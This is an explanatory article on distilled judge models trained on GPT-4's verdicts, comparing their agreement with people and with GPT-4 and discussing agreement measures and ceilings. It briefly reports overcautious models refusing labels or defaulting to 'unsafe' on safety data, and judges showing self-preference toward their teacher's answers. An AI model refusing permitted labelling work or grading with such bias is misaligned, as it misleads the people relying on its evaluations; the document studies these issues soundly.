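# Do judge models trained on GPT-4's verdicts agree with people or with GPT-4?

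## What a distilled judge is and the two standards it can be held to

A judge model is a language model that grades what other language models write. Developers need such grades to compare two versions of a chatbot or to see whether a change in training helped, and most of what people ask a chatbot has no single right answer for a program to check against. Older automatic measures count the words an answer shares with a reference text, which can easily mislead. *JudgeLM* (Zhu, Wang and Wang, 2023) describes a question about a band that has released two albums and then makes two more. The correct answer, "4", scores zero on ROUGE, a standard measure of word overlap, while an answer that breaks off after "Rosslyn Mountain Boys produced" scores 0.30.

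Human graders would not make that mistake, but they are slow and expensive. So in 2023 many researchers began to use GPT-4, then OpenAI's strongest model, as the grader. They gave it a question, one or more answers, and instructions for marking them. Its verdicts matched people's often enough to be useful.

A *distilled judge* is a substitute for that grader. It is an open language model (one whose weights anyone can download and run) that its makers fine-tuned on judgements written by a stronger model. Fine-tuning is further training on examples of one task. The stronger model is called the *teacher*, and is GPT-4 unless another name appears. Some trained judges are not distilled. Wolfe's *Finetuning LLM Judges for Evaluation* describes an early one that learned from 20,000 human votes on Chatbot Arena, a website where visitors compare the answers of two models. In *Learning LLM-as-a-Judge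 for Preference Alignment*, a model learned from contrasting judgements that it had generated itself from preference data.

### Scoring one answer or choosing between two

In *direct assessment* the judge sees one answer and gives it a score, usually from 1 to 5. Kim, Suk and colleagues (2024), in *Prometheus 2*, write this as a function:

$$f_{\text{direct}}: (i, r, a, e) \mapsto (v, s), \quad s \in \{1, 2, 3, 4, 5\}$$

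Here the judge receives the user's instruction *i*, the response to grade *r*, a reference answer *a* that deserves full marks, and an evaluation criterion *e*. It writes its feedback *v* before giving the score *s* because earlier work had found that a model's scores track people's more closely when it writes its reasons first.

In *pairwise comparison* the judge sees two answers to the same instruction and picks the better one:

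$$f_{\text{pair}}: (i, r_m, r_n, a, e) \mapsto (v, s), \quad s \in \{m, n\}$$

Not all judges fit these definitions exactly. JudgeLM sees two answers side by side and scores each one. The higher score wins, and equal scores count as a tie. It gives its reasons after the scores, so the user can skip them to save time. A judge built for direct assessment can also compare two answers if someone runs it on each separately, but it often gives both the same score. In pairwise comparison, the order of the answers can sway the verdict. Several makers tried to train this out by showing the judge each pair in both orders.

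### Why people replaced GPT-4

Cost was the obvious reason to train distilled judges. *Prometheus* (Kim, Shin and colleagues, 2023) estimates that using GPT-4 to grade four model variants, each in four sizes, on 1,000 test items costs over $2,000. The smallest JudgeLM, with 7 billion parameters, grades 5,000 pairs of answers in three minutes on eight A100 chips.

Privacy was another reason to distill a judge. Anyone who uses GPT-4 as a judge has to send the text to OpenAI. Wang, Yu and colleagues (2023), in *PandaLM*, wanted a judge that ran locally to avoid leaking data, and a company testing an unreleased model may want the same. The weights of a local judge also stay fixed, whereas OpenAI can change the model behind its service at any time, so a researcher who repeats an experiment six months later may be using a different judge without knowing it.

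These are reasons to want an open judge, but the reason to train it on data from GPT-4 is more practical. Kim, Shin and colleagues found that even the largest open model they tried, with 70 billion parameters, could not match proprietary models at grading by a custom criterion, so open models needed training for the task. PandaLM's makers thought it impractical to get enough judgements from people, whereas a strong model could write them in bulk.

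Ready-made models still do a good deal of judging in 2026. In *Alignment with Reflect-Reasoning* (2026), Claude Opus 4.8 compares pairs of answers, with 162 human annotators as a check. In *UDHRBench* (2026), four off-the-shelf models judge without fine-tuning. In *FormalScience* (2026), GPT-4.1-mini judges and a small open model gives a second opinion. None of the three relies on a judge trained on a stronger model's verdicts, but three papers are too few to show how common such training still is.

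### How GPT-4 wrote the Feedback Collection

Kim, Shin and colleagues trained their judge, Prometheus, on a dataset they named the Feedback Collection. GPT-4 wrote nearly all of it, including the answers.

The authors first wrote 50 scoring rubrics by hand. Each rubric has a criterion and five short descriptions of what earns each score from 1 to 5. The criterion can be as specific as whether a text is formal enough to send to one's boss. To expand the set to 1,000, they showed GPT-4 four rubrics at random, asked it to write another, and then had it paraphrase the new ones so that the judge would not depend on particular wording. They repeated this for ten rounds.

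GPT-4 then wrote 20 instructions for each rubric, 20,000 in total, and a reference answer worth a 5 for each instruction. The prompt for this step directed GPT-4 to be as detailed as possible (unless the rubric concerned brevity) and to make the answer look like something a well-prompted GPT-4 would normally produce. The dataset's examples of a perfect answer were therefore meant to resemble GPT-4's usual output.

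GPT-4 then wrote the answers that the judge would train on. For each of 20,000 instructions, it was prompted once for every score from 1 to 5 to write an answer that would get that score, along with feedback explaining why. The last sentence of the feedback had to state the score. This produced 100,000 answers, with 20,000 at every score to keep the judge from learning to favor some scores over others. GPT-4 was also told to match the reference answer's length in sentences, because models used as graders tend to reward length. Most answers were near 200 tokens (a token is a word or a piece of one) whatever their score.

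One answer written this way, from the matching test data, explains photosynthesis to a middle-school pupil. The rubric measures whether a non-expert could follow it. The answer is accurate, but GPT-4 gives it a 3 because it is full of chemical formulas and words like "chloroplasts".

Kim and colleagues chose each score first, and GPT-4 then wrote an answer to fit it and a justification for it. The label on each training example is therefore an *intended score*, the score GPT-4 was asked to write for. A *live verdict* is the score GPT-4 gives when someone shows it an answer and asks for a grade. The two can differ, because GPT-4 may be asked for an answer that deserves a 2 and write one that it would grade as a 3. Kim and colleagues acknowledge that GPT-4 agrees less well with its own data for this reason.

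They then fine-tuned the 7- and 13-billion-parameter versions of Llama-2-Chat, an open chat model from Meta. The model reads the instruction, the answer, the rubric and the reference answer, and learns to produce the feedback and then the score.

Prometheus 2 reuses the same answers for pairwise comparison. Five answers to an instruction make ten possible pairs, so 20,000 instructions give 200,000 pairs. The answer with the higher intended score counts as the winner. A later version of GPT-4 wrote new feedback on the two answers' similarities and differences, but again it did not choose the winner. The developers trained one model to score single answers and another to compare pairs, then merged their weights into a single judge.

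### Who labelled what

Other distilled judges have different histories, and published descriptions of them conflict. Auto-J is the most confusing case. *An Empirical Study of LLM-as-a-Judge for LLM Evaluation* (Huang, Qu and colleagues, 2024) lists its training annotations as human, while *Self-Judge* (2024) describes it as distilled from GPT-4.

Auto-J is a distilled judge because GPT-4 wrote all of its training judgements, though human preferences were used to filter the paired comparisons. Li, Sun and colleagues (2023), in *Generative Judge for Evaluating Alignment*, started with public datasets in which people had marked which of two answers they preferred. They had GPT-4 compare the same pairs and write out its reasoning, then discarded every pair on which GPT-4 and the human label disagreed. This left 3,436 pairs, so Auto-J was never trained on a pair where the two disagreed. For direct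 assessment, GPT-4 wrote feedback and a rating for each of 960 single answers, with no human label to check them against.

It is less clear whether JudgeLM's test labels reflect human or GPT-4 judgments. Zhu and colleagues write that they checked and re-annotated the whole test set to match human preference, but they also call GPT-4's annotations the ground truth and present their main results as agreement with GPT-4. Huang and colleagues also list the labels as GPT-4's. It is safer to treat them that way, in which case the main results measure JudgeLM's agreement with its teacher.

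PandaLM's teacher was GPT-3.5, though Wolfe mistakenly names GPT-4. So PandaLM's agreement with GPT-4 doesn't show how well it agrees with the model it learned from.

| Judge | Base model | Who wrote the answers | Who labelled the training data | Who labelled the test data |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PandaLM, by Wang and colleagues | LLaMA | Five open models tuned on the same instructions | GPT-3.5 | Three people per item |
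| JudgeLM, by Zhu and colleagues | Vicuna | 11 open models, plus some reference answers | GPT-4 | GPT-4, with re-annotation by the authors of unclear extent |
| Auto-J, by Li and colleagues | LLaMA-2-13B-chat | Various models, taken mostly from public preference datasets | GPT-4; pairs survive only where the human label agrees | People for pairs; GPT-4 for ratings of single answers |
| Prometheus, by Kim and colleagues | Llama-2-Chat (7B, 13B) | GPT-4, to order | GPT-4 (intended scores) | GPT-4 (intended scores on one set, live verdicts on three); people on a 45-item sample and two preference sets |
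| Prometheus 2, by Kim and colleagues | Mistral-7B-Instruct, Mixtral-8x7B-Instruct | GPT-4, to order | GPT-4 (intended scores, which also decide the pairs) | GPT-4 and Claude 3 Opus for most single answers; people for three of four pairwise sets and part of one scoring set |

Some of these tests are *in-domain test sets*, which are made by the same procedure as the training data. Prometheus has one called Feedback Bench, for which GPT-4 again wrote answers to match intended scores, and those scores again serve as the labels. Auto-J also has one, but people labelled its pairs. With either kind of label, a good result on an in-domain test may only mean that the judge has learned patterns specific to that procedure.

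### When GPT-4 and people disagree

Suppose someone asks a chatbot how long to boil an egg for a runny yolk. One answer is a single sentence, "Boil it for six minutes, then put it straight into cold water." The other is four paragraphs about egg size, altitude and whether to salt the water, with the six-minute time near the end. GPT-4 prefers the long answer, but two people, asked separately, prefer the short one.

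Suppose GPT-4 prefers the longer of two answers and two people prefer the shorter one. A distilled judge that cannot call a tie has to agree with either GPT-4 or the people. Whether a test counts its choice as correct depends on whether the test uses a *human reference*, which is a set of scores or preferences that people gave, or a *teacher reference*, which is a set that GPT-4 gave. Agreement above 90% with one reference tells you rather little about agreement with the other. When GPT-4 and people prefer the same answer, a single choice matches both, so a judge can do well against either reference without showing which it would follow when they disagree.

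The makers of these judges chose their training data in ways that would treat such cases differently. JudgeLM's method would put GPT-4's vote for the long answer into the training set as the correct verdict. Li and colleagues would have dropped the pair. The case could not arise in this form in the Feedback Collection, because GPT-4 wrote every answer there to a score fixed in advance, and neither people nor GPT-4 chose between answers.

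The right reference depends on what the judge is for. A researcher who wants to reproduce a GPT-4-graded leaderboard at lower cost needs a faithful copy of GPT-4, so the teacher reference is the right test. A company that wants to know which answer its customers will like needs the human reference. In either case, training pushes the judge towards the teacher because it rewards matching the teacher's output.

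Neither GPT-4's verdicts nor people's are fully consistent. GPT-4 may give the same answer a 3 one day and a 4 the next, and two people may rate the same answer differently. The *ceiling* is the highest agreement one can expect between a judge and either reference, given this inconsistency.

Suppose GPT-4 wrote the long egg answer. Its vote might then reflect *self-preference*, a model's tendency to rate its own answers above their merit. A distilled judge could learn the same preference from GPT-4 and favour GPT-4's answers more often than they are better, which is called *teacher preference bias*. The bias might come from verdicts that already lean towards GPT-4's writing, or from training answers like those in the Feedback Collection, where GPT-4's usual style defines what a 5 looks like. The egg example alone could not prove this bias, since a long answer by GPT-4 is sometimes the better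 one. A preference for GPT-4's answers is biased only if it exceeds what their merit justifies, and measuring merit takes a standard that GPT-4 did not set.

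## Choosing a measure of agreement and finding its ceiling

Studies of distilled judges measure agreement with different formulas, and the same verdicts can look excellent under one and mediocre under another. An agreement figure is also hard to interpret without knowing its ceiling, the highest value a judge could be expected to reach.

### Measures for choices and labels

*Percent agreement* is the share of items on which the judge and the reference give the same verdict. Researchers usually call it accuracy when they treat the reference as the truth. Two raters can often agree without reading the items. If each says "acceptable" at random 80% of the time, both say it on 0.8 × 0.8 = 64% of items and both say "unacceptable" on 0.2 × 0.2 = 4%, so they agree on 68%. If 80% of the reference labels are "acceptable", a judge that always says "acceptable" scores 80%.

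*Cohen's kappa* takes this free agreement out:

$$\kappa = \frac{p_o - p_e}{1 - p_e}$$

Here $p_o$ is the observed agreement and $p_e$ is the agreement expected if each rater guessed at random but used each label at their usual rate. If the two raters above agree on 84% of items, kappa is (0.84 − 0.68) / (1 − 0.68) = 0.5, which is halfway between guessing and perfect agreement. The same 84% would give a kappa of 0.68 if the labels split evenly and 0.11 if they split 90 to 10, so kappas from test sets with different mixes of labels are not directly comparable.

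*Scott's pi* uses the same formula but calculates $p_e$ from the two raters' pooled choices. Its value differs from kappa's when the judge favors one kind of answer more than the person does. Suppose a judge and a person compare 100 pairs, each with a long and a short answer. The person picks the long one 50 times, the judge picks it 80 times, and they agree on 70 pairs. Kappa is 0.40 and pi is 0.34. Kappa uses each rater's own rate of picking long answers, while pi assumes both raters share one rate, which makes chance agreement higher and the score lower.

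Kappa and pi often differ very little in practice. In *BibTeX Citation Hallucinations in Scientific Publishing Agents* (2026), a model and a person each gave one of three labels to 521 fields of bibliography entries. They agreed on 80.4%, and kappa and pi are both 0.67. But in 44 of the 102 disagreements, the model chose the label F and the person chose P. No single coefficient shows a lean like that, so the full table of verdicts is worth printing.

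A test can count ties as a third verdict, so that random guessing scores 33%, or drop every pair on which either side called a tie, so that guessing scores 50%. *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena* (Zheng, Chiang and colleagues, 2023) reports both versions. With ties counted, GPT-4 matched a person's vote on 66% of comparisons and Claude-v1, an early model from Anthropic, on 54%. With ties dropped, both reached 85%. Dropping ties favors a judge that calls ties on close comparisons, and Claude equaled GPT-4 only because fewer of its comparisons remained (648 of 1,341, against 859 of 1,343 for GPT-4).

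### Measures for scores

When answers are scored from 1 to 5, exact agreement counts a 4 and a 1 as equally wrong if the reference score is 5, so most studies report a correlation instead. *Pearson's correlation* runs from −1 to 1 and measures how closely the judge's scores follow a straight line when plotted against the reference scores. *Spearman's rank correlation* is Pearson's correlation computed on the ranks of the scores, so it measures only how well the judge orders the answers.

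Neither correlation depends on how generous the judge is. If people give four answers 1, 2, 3 and 4 and the judge gives them 2, 3, 4 and 5, both correlations are a perfect 1, although the judge never gave the same score as the people. This doesn't matter if the scores are only used to rank chatbots, but it is a serious fault if a company releases every answer that scores 4 or more. The average difference between the two sets of scores reveals the problem.

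Correlation also depends on how much the answers vary in quality. An even spread of scores, like the Feedback Collection's, raises the correlation because telling a 1 from a 5 is easy. The same judge with the same errors would correlate less well on answers from two good chatbots when nearly all of them deserve a 4.

A judge with high agreement can also bias a comparison if its few mistakes favour one system. *How to Run Statistics over LLM Judges and Trust the Results* (2026) measured how often a statistical test on a judge's scores finds an effect that does not exist. On rating-scale data, for most agreement measures, this error rate was highest in the range conventionally called "almost perfect" agreement. It stayed high through 0.90 and returned to normal only above 0.99. The paper's remedy is to always correct the judge's scores with a sample of human labels. These results are a reason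 not to treat a distilled judge's high agreement as evidence against teacher preference bias.

### How far people agree on MT-Bench

MT-Bench is a set of 80 two-turn questions that Zheng and colleagues wrote to test chatbots. Six models answered them, from GPT-4 down to LLaMA-13B, and 58 people, mostly graduate students, voted on which of two answers was better. GPT-4 judged the pairs in both orders, and a verdict that changed with the order counted as a tie. Zheng and colleagues define agreement as the probability that two judges, one chosen at random from each type being compared, vote the same way on a randomly chosen question.

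| Who is compared | First turn, ties counted | First turn, ties dropped | Second turn, ties counted | Second turn, ties dropped |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two people | 63% | 81% | 67% | 82% |
| GPT-4 comparing pairs, and a person | 66% | 85% | 66% | 85% |
| GPT-4 scoring single answers, and a person | 60% | 85% | 59% | 84% |
| GPT-4 comparing pairs, and the human majority | 67% | 85% | 68% | 85% |
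| A person and the human majority | 81% | 90% | 83% | 91% |

The paper's headline claim, that GPT-4 agrees with people over 80% of the time, relies on the figures without ties. In those figures, GPT-4 agrees with a person slightly more often than two people agree with each other. This doesn't mean GPT-4 judges better than people, because any judge that tends to vote with the majority can beat the human–human figure. Suppose three people vote A, A and B. Only one of the three pairs of people agrees, so human agreement is one third, but a judge that votes A agrees with two of the three people. The human–human figure is therefore not a ceiling.

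Zheng and colleagues use a different upper bound, the agreement between one person and the human majority. GPT-4 falls about 5 points short of it when ties are excluded and about 15 points short when they are included. This bound is too high, because each person's own vote counts towards the majority. When two people vote and differ, the scoring rule gives each of them half a point, so the bound is halfway between human–human agreement and 100%. The published numbers fit this almost exactly: human–human agreement of 63% gives a bound of 81%, 81% gives 90%, 67% gives 83% and 82% gives 91%. A judge that had not seen the votes could reach the bound only by luck. A fair ceiling lies somewhere between human–human agreement and this bound, and finding it requires comparing each person with the majority of the *other* people.

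The 85% also depends on which models MT-Bench paired. GPT-4's agreement with people rose from 70% to nearly 100% as the gap between the two models' win rates grew, and MT-Bench includes many pairs that are easy to judge, such as GPT-4 against LLaMA-13B. For two chatbots of similar quality, 70% is a better estimate of how often GPT-4 agrees with people.

### One person, a majority or an expert

One person's label reflects both their taste and their mistakes. When voters on MT-Bench disagreed with GPT-4, the researchers showed them GPT-4's reasoning. The voters found it reasonable in 75% of cases and were willing to change their vote in 34%. Some had probably missed something and others may just have been persuaded, but the figures don't separate the two.

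A majority vote cancels some individual mistakes, but it hides the minority's view because a 2–1 split is recorded the same way as a unanimous vote. Experts may apply different criteria altogether. The MT-Bench researchers also voted themselves, and GPT-4 matched their votes on 92% of first-turn comparisons without ties, against 85% for the people they had recruited. The 92% figure comes from only 201 votes, but the seven-point difference between the two groups of voters is about as large as many of the gaps between judges that papers report.

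Human raters sometimes agree so closely that a judge's disagreement with them is hard to blame on the raters. In *When Consistency Does Not Mean Reliability* (2026), the scores of any two of nine raters correlated at 0.967 on average. Where people agree less, it helps to report their agreement with each other next to the judge's agreement with them. *EUDAIMONIA* (2026) did this for a judge that decided whether responses broke a given rule. The judge agreed with a person 86.7% of the time (kappa 0.71), and two people agreed 88.9% of the time (kappa 0.76). The human figure comes from 90 comparisons, so it could be off by six or seven points either way, and a real difference between the two rates could easily go undetected.

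### Agreement by task and by rater in JUDGE-BENCH

MT-Bench covers one kind of judgement. In *LLMs instead of Human Judges?*, Bavaresco, Bernardi and colleagues (2024) combined 20 datasets of human judgements, with over 70,000 items, into JUDGE-BENCH. They ran 11 general-purpose models on it, usually with the instructions given to the human raters. They measured agreement with kappa for categories and Spearman's correlation for graded scores. None of the models was a distilled judge, but the results show how much agreement depends on the task. GPT-4o, a successor to GPT-4, averaged a kappa of 0.28 and a correlation of 0.50, with a huge spread around both.

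| What people judged | Dataset | Measure | GPT-4o | Human upper bound |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Which answer follows the instruction | LLMBar, natural | Kappa | 0.84 | – |
| The same, with wrong answers built to fool a judge | LLMBar, adversarial | Kappa | 0.58 | – |
| Whether a summary is factually consistent | QAGS | Kappa | 0.72 | 0.74 |
| Whether a logical argument is valid | Inferential strategies | Kappa | 0.42 | 1.0 |
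| Whether a chatbot's reply is safe | DICES-990 | Kappa | −0.24 | 0.27 |
| Quality of reasoning on maths problems | ROSCOE-GSM8K | Spearman | 0.82 | – |
| Quality of a generated recipe | Recipe-generation | Spearman | 0.78 | 0.65 |
| English–German translation | WMT 2020 | Spearman | 0.63 | 0.81 |
| Quality of a reply in a conversation | Topical Chat | Spearman | 0.26 | 0.56 |
| Chinese–English translation | WMT 2023 | Spearman | 0.17 | – |

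A few of the low scores reflect the models' answering habits more than their judgement. On the safety dataset, models tended to answer "unsure" or "unsafe" rather than "safe". On a set of medical questions they often refused to give a label, and Bavaresco and colleagues replaced each missing label with a random one, which pulled agreement towards zero.

On the graded datasets, every model agreed better with non-expert raters than with experts. Bavaresco and colleagues suggest, speculatively, that non-experts may rely on surface features that models also pick up. But the expert and non-expert datasets also cover different tasks, such as the WMT 2020 translations, which professional translators graded, so part of the gap may come from the tasks. Task differences may also explain part of their finding that models match people better on human-written text than on machine-written text, though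 that finding ought to worry anyone who uses a judge to grade chatbots.

The upper bounds in the table have the same flaw as the one for MT-Bench. For graded scores, Bavaresco and colleagues correlated one rater's scores with the combined scores of all the raters, including that rater. If three people scored answers at random, each person's scores would still correlate at about 0.58 with the average of the three, because a third of that average is their own score. On Topical Chat, the bound is 0.56, and the raters had a Krippendorff's alpha (a relative of kappa that handles any number of raters) of only 0.08. So the bound is roughly what noise alone would produce, and GPT-4o's 0.26 may be closer to the real ceiling than the 0.56 bound suggests.

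### Correcting for an unreliable reference

There is an old way to estimate how well a judge would correlate with a noise-free reference. It depends on *reliability*, the share of the variation in a set of scores that would repeat if the scoring were done again. *A standard for test reliability in group research* gives the relationship, which goes back to the psychologist Charles Spearman:

$$\rho_{XY} = \rho_{T(X)T(Y)}\sqrt{\rho_X \rho_Y}$$

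The left side is the correlation one observes, $\rho_{T(X)T(Y)}$ is the correlation between the error-free scores, and $\rho_X$ and $\rho_Y$ are the two reliabilities. Even if the error-free scores matched perfectly, the observed correlation could not be expected to exceed the square root of the product of the reliabilities. That is the ceiling. Dividing by it gives the corrected correlation:

$$r'_{xy} = \frac{r_{xy}}{\sqrt{r_{xx} r_{yy}}}$$

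Suppose one person's scores have a reliability of 0.4, the judge's have 0.9, and the two correlate at 0.48. The ceiling is √(0.4 × 0.9) = 0.6, and the corrected correlation is 0.48 / 0.6 = 0.80.

The reliability used in the correction must be that of the reference the judge is compared with. If one rater has reliability *r*, the average of *k* raters has a higher reliability of $k r / (1 + (k-1) r)$. Averaging three raters with a reliability of 0.4 each gives a reliability of 0.67, which raises the ceiling to 0.77. Comparing a judge with the three-rater average but correcting with the single-rater reliability overstates the judge's agreement. When the reference is GPT-4, the reliability to use is GPT-4's consistency with itself.

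The correction is unstable when the reliabilities are low or come from little data. *Why many studies of individual differences with inhibition tasks may not localize correlations* tried it in a small simulation where the true correlation was 0.80. The corrected values ranged from 0.38 to 1.72, though no real correlation can exceed 1. *Inference for Disattenuated Correlations* derives a standard error that takes in the uncertainty of all three estimates:

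$$SE^2 = \frac{s_\rho^2}{\hat r_1 \hat r_2} + \frac{1}{4}\,\frac{\hat\rho^2}{\hat r_1 \hat r_2}\left(\frac{s_1^2}{\hat r_1^2} + \frac{s_2^2}{\hat r_2^2}\right)$$

Here $\hat\rho$ is the observed correlation, $\hat r_1$ and $\hat r_2$ are the reliabilities, and each *s* is the standard error of one of these estimates. In the example above, standard errors of 0.05 for the correlation, 0.08 for the person's reliability and 0.02 for the judge's give a standard error of about 0.12 for the corrected correlation of 0.80. The 95% interval runs from 0.57 to just over 1, so the result is compatible with either a mediocre judge or a perfect one.

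A worse problem for distilled judges is that the correction assumes the two sides make independent errors. If the judge and the people both overrate long answers, their shared mistake raises the correlation, and the correction then inflates it further. *From Self-Confidence to Statistical Accuracy* (2026) relies on a similar assumption to correct a judge's measured error rates for mistakes in the human labels. With right-or-wrong labels, two raters who are each right 90% of the time and make independent errors agree on 82% of items (both right on 81%, both wrong on 1%). If they make identical errors, they agree on 100%, but neither is any more accurate. A distilled judge learned from GPT-4's verdicts, mistakes included, so there is no good reason to expect independent errors when GPT-4 is the reference.

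### Testing whether a judge can replace a person

Even with a well-chosen measure and a sound ceiling, someone still has to decide whether a kappa of, say, 0.6 is good enough. *The Alternative Annotator Test for LLM-as-a-Judge* (Calderon, Reichart and Dror, 2025) proposes a test that gives a yes-or-no result. It needs at least three people to label the same 50 to 100 items.

The alternative annotator test leaves out one person at a time and compares both the model's label and that person's label for each item with the labels of the remaining people. The share of items on which the model does at least as well as the person is $\rho^f$, and the share on which the person does at least as well as the model is $\rho^h$. A paired t-test checks whether $\rho^f > \rho^h - \varepsilon$, where $\varepsilon$ is an allowance for the extra cost of human labels. After a correction for running several tests,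 the model passes if the result is significant for at least half of the people. Each person is compared only with other people's labels, so the test avoids the flaw in the MT-Bench bound.

The size of the allowance ε can change whether the model wins. Suppose that on 100 items the model does better than the left-out person on 10, worse on 15 and equally well on 75. Then $\rho^f$ is 0.85 and $\rho^h$ is 0.90. With ε at 0.15, the t-statistic is −2.0, and the model wins against that person (before the correction for several tests) despite having done slightly worse. With ε at zero, it does not win. Calderon and colleagues found that on nine of their ten datasets at least one model passed with some prompt, and closed models such as GPT-4o did better than the open ones they tried.

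Most human preference data does not come from a fixed group of people who all label every item. *AltRA-Test* (Omar, Dror and colleagues, 2026) removed the requirement for such a group, which 11 of its 20 datasets could not have met. The test draws a random sample of items and at least three human labels for each, and computes Krippendorff's alpha. It then replaces one label per item with the model's and computes alpha again. The test repeats this many times, and the model passes if the second alpha plus a small allowance is higher than the all-human alpha in at least 95% of the repetitions. By default the allowance is a tenth of the human disagreement, so alpha may fall from 0.40 to about 0.34, but from 0.90 only to 0.89.

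Omar and colleagues ran 18 models through this test. With a standard prompt that had the models reason first, they passed in 71 of 201 combinations of model and dataset. With the best prompt for each model, they passed in 95, still under half. Whether a model passed depended most on the dataset. About 100 items were often enough to run the test. Omar and colleagues recommend it only where human alpha is at least 0.2, because below that the raters share little judgement for a model to preserve. They also warn that a model can pass while disagreeing with a smaller group of raters, because the swapped label comes from the whole pool.

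Either test needs several separate human labels for each item, which PandaLM's test set has and JudgeLM's lacks.

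## Measuring agreement with the GPT-4 teacher

Comparing a distilled judge with GPT-4 takes no human raters, but researchers must choose which GPT-4 outputs to use as labels. Kim and colleagues tested Prometheus against intended scores on its in-domain test set, Feedback Bench, and against live verdicts on three other test sets. Prometheus beats GPT-4 on the intended scores but falls far short of it on the live verdicts.

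### Beating the teacher on intended scores

Feedback Bench has 1,000 new instructions that reuse rubrics from the training data and another 1,000 with 50 new rubrics. On both halves, the scores of the 13-billion-parameter Prometheus have a Pearson correlation of 0.86 with the intended scores. The correlation is 0.74 when GPT-4-0613, the June 2023 version that wrote the answers, grades them.

That doesn't make the student a better judge than its teacher. When GPT-4 writes an answer that misses its target score, the label stays at the target, so GPT-4 loses marks for grading the answer correctly. The 0.74 therefore partly measures how well GPT-4 writes answers that match their target scores.

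Prometheus also has an advantage over GPT-4 because it trained on 100,000 answers that GPT-4 wrote to match requested scores. Suppose that GPT-4, when asked for an answer that deserves a 2, usually opens well and then skips half the task. A judge can learn to give that pattern a 2 even when the missing half hardly matters, so it would match the label while grading badly. Kim and colleagues call it natural for a model to beat GPT-4 on test data so close to its training data.

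In a side experiment, Kim and colleagues trained a 7-billion-parameter version without showing it the rubrics. On the new rubrics, its scores still correlated with the intended scores at 0.745, about as well as those of GPT-4-0613, which did see the rubric (0.743). This suggests that the answers themselves reveal much of the intended score, since a judge that doesn't know the criterion shouldn't do this well if the score depends on it. Probably an answer that GPT-4 wrote to earn a 1 is visibly worse than the reference answer in most respects. When they left out the reference answer instead, the correlation dropped to 0.626.

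### The same judge against live verdicts

For the live verdicts, GPT-4-0613 graded answers to 80 questions from Vicuna Bench, 80 from MT-Bench and 200 from FLASK, a test set that uses 12 broad criteria such as factuality and conciseness. Chatbots such as Vicuna and ChatGPT wrote the answers without being given a target score. The figures below are Pearson correlations.

| Judge | Intended scores: Feedback Bench, new rubrics | Live verdicts: Vicuna Bench | Live verdicts: MT-Bench | Live verdicts: FLASK |
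|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-Chat 13B (the base model) | 0.450 | 0.211 | −0.020 | 0.265 |
| The base model after training on FLASK data | 0.454 | 0.307 | 0.417 | 0.517 |
| Prometheus 13B | 0.860 | 0.466 | 0.473 | 0.467 |
| GPT-3.5 | 0.563 | 0.270 | 0.275 | 0.422 |
| GPT-4-0314 (March 2023) | 0.753 | 0.833 | 0.857 | 0.785 |
| GPT-4-0613 (June 2023) | 0.743 | 0.925 | 0.952 | 0.835 |

In the last three columns, the bottom row shows GPT-4's agreement with itself. Kim and colleagues ran GPT-4-0613 six times on each answer, three times to set the reference and three times for the comparison. If they averaged each set of three, these figures overstate the reliability of a single run. Under that assumption, the formula for averaged raters gives a single-run reliability of about 0.80 on Vicuna Bench, 0.87 on MT-Bench and 0.63 on FLASK. The ceiling for anyone who queries GPT-4 only once per answer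 would be based on those lower numbers.

Most of Prometheus's shortfall is real disagreement with GPT-4, and GPT-4's inconsistency explains very little of it. If Prometheus's own scores were perfectly repeatable, correcting for GPT-4's noise would raise its three correlations only to 0.48, 0.48 and 0.51. If Prometheus had a reliability of 0.8, they would rise to between 0.54 and 0.57.

Some of what Prometheus learned in training carries over to other models' answers. On MT-Bench, its scores correlate moderately with GPT-4's, while its base model's scores had no relation to them. Prometheus also agrees with GPT-4 more than GPT-3.5 does on all three sets, though the samples are too small to tell by how much. With 80 answers, the 95% interval around its MT-Bench correlation of 0.473 runs from about 0.28 to 0.63.

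The judge trained on FLASK data also performs better on questions like those it was trained on. Kim and colleagues trained it on 30,000 scored answers from FLASK. It outperforms Prometheus on the held-out FLASK questions but does no better than the untrained base model on Feedback Bench.

Kim and colleagues suspect that Prometheus drops from 0.86 to about 0.47 because its training instructions are long and detailed, while those in the other test sets are short. That may be part of the reason, but the labels also changed from intended scores to live verdicts, and different models wrote the answers, so these figures don't show how much each change contributed.

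### JudgeLM's 90%

JudgeLM learned from verdicts GPT-4 actually gave, so its agreement with GPT-4 doesn't have the problem of intended scores. Zhu and colleagues report agreement with the teacher "exceeding 90%", which they say is higher than agreement between people, citing 82% from MT-Bench.

The 90% figure comes from the 33-billion-parameter JudgeLM, trained on all 100,000 samples. Judging without reference answers, it gave the same verdict as GPT-4 on 90.06% of the 5,000 pairs in JudgeLM's own validation set. This version lacked the techniques that Zhu and colleagues developed to make the judge more reliable, such as training on each pair in both orders. With them, the 33B model agrees with GPT-4 on 89.03% of pairs without reference answers and 89.32% with reference answers. For the 7B model, the figures are 81.11% and 84.08%.

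Much of the 90% agreement is possible without training on GPT-4's verdicts. GPT-3.5 had no such training and still agreed with GPT-4 on 73.83% of the pairs. Its F1 score, which combines how often a judge's verdicts of each kind match GPT-4's with how many of GPT-4's verdicts of that kind it finds, was only 52.85, against 82.64 for the finished 33B JudgeLM. The gap between the two models is wider on F1 than on percent agreement, most likely because GPT-3.5 did badly on the less common verdicts.

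The 82% is the rate at which two people on MT-Bench agreed on the second turn of a conversation, with ties dropped. JudgeLM's 90% counts ties. The same people agreed on only 67% when ties were counted, so treating ties the same way would make JudgeLM look even better. The comparison would still be wrong, because the two people judged separately, while JudgeLM had trained on 100,000 of GPT-4's verdicts before predicting more of them. The plain 33B model reached 85.38% after training on only 3,500 verdicts. JudgeLM's 90% therefore measures how well a model can learn one grader's habits. The two figures also come from different questions and different chatbots.

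Zhu and colleagues also ran a fairer comparison on JudgeLM's own benchmark, using one person's labels as the reference. The 33B JudgeLM matched that person on 90.72% of pairs, GPT-4 on 84.48% and a second person on 79.82%. These figures support the claim about people far better than the headline result does, but they come from only two people's labels. Zhu and colleagues annotated the validation set themselves, then refined their labels after comparing them with GPT-4's. If the reference labels are the refined ones, they may be biased towards GPT-4.

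Oddly, a judge trained only on GPT-4's verdicts also matches a person six points better than GPT-4 does. Perhaps training on many verdicts smooths out some of GPT-4's inconsistency. When Zhu and colleagues swapped the order of the two answers, GPT-4 kept its verdict on only 85.82% of pairs, while the finished 33B JudgeLM kept its own on 91.36%. The 85.82% is a rough estimate of how often GPT-4 agrees with itself on this data, though it would probably do better if it judged the answers again in the same order. JudgeLM agrees with GPT-4's recorded verdicts more often than that, so, like Prometheus, it predicts GPT-4's labels better than GPT-4 reproduces them.

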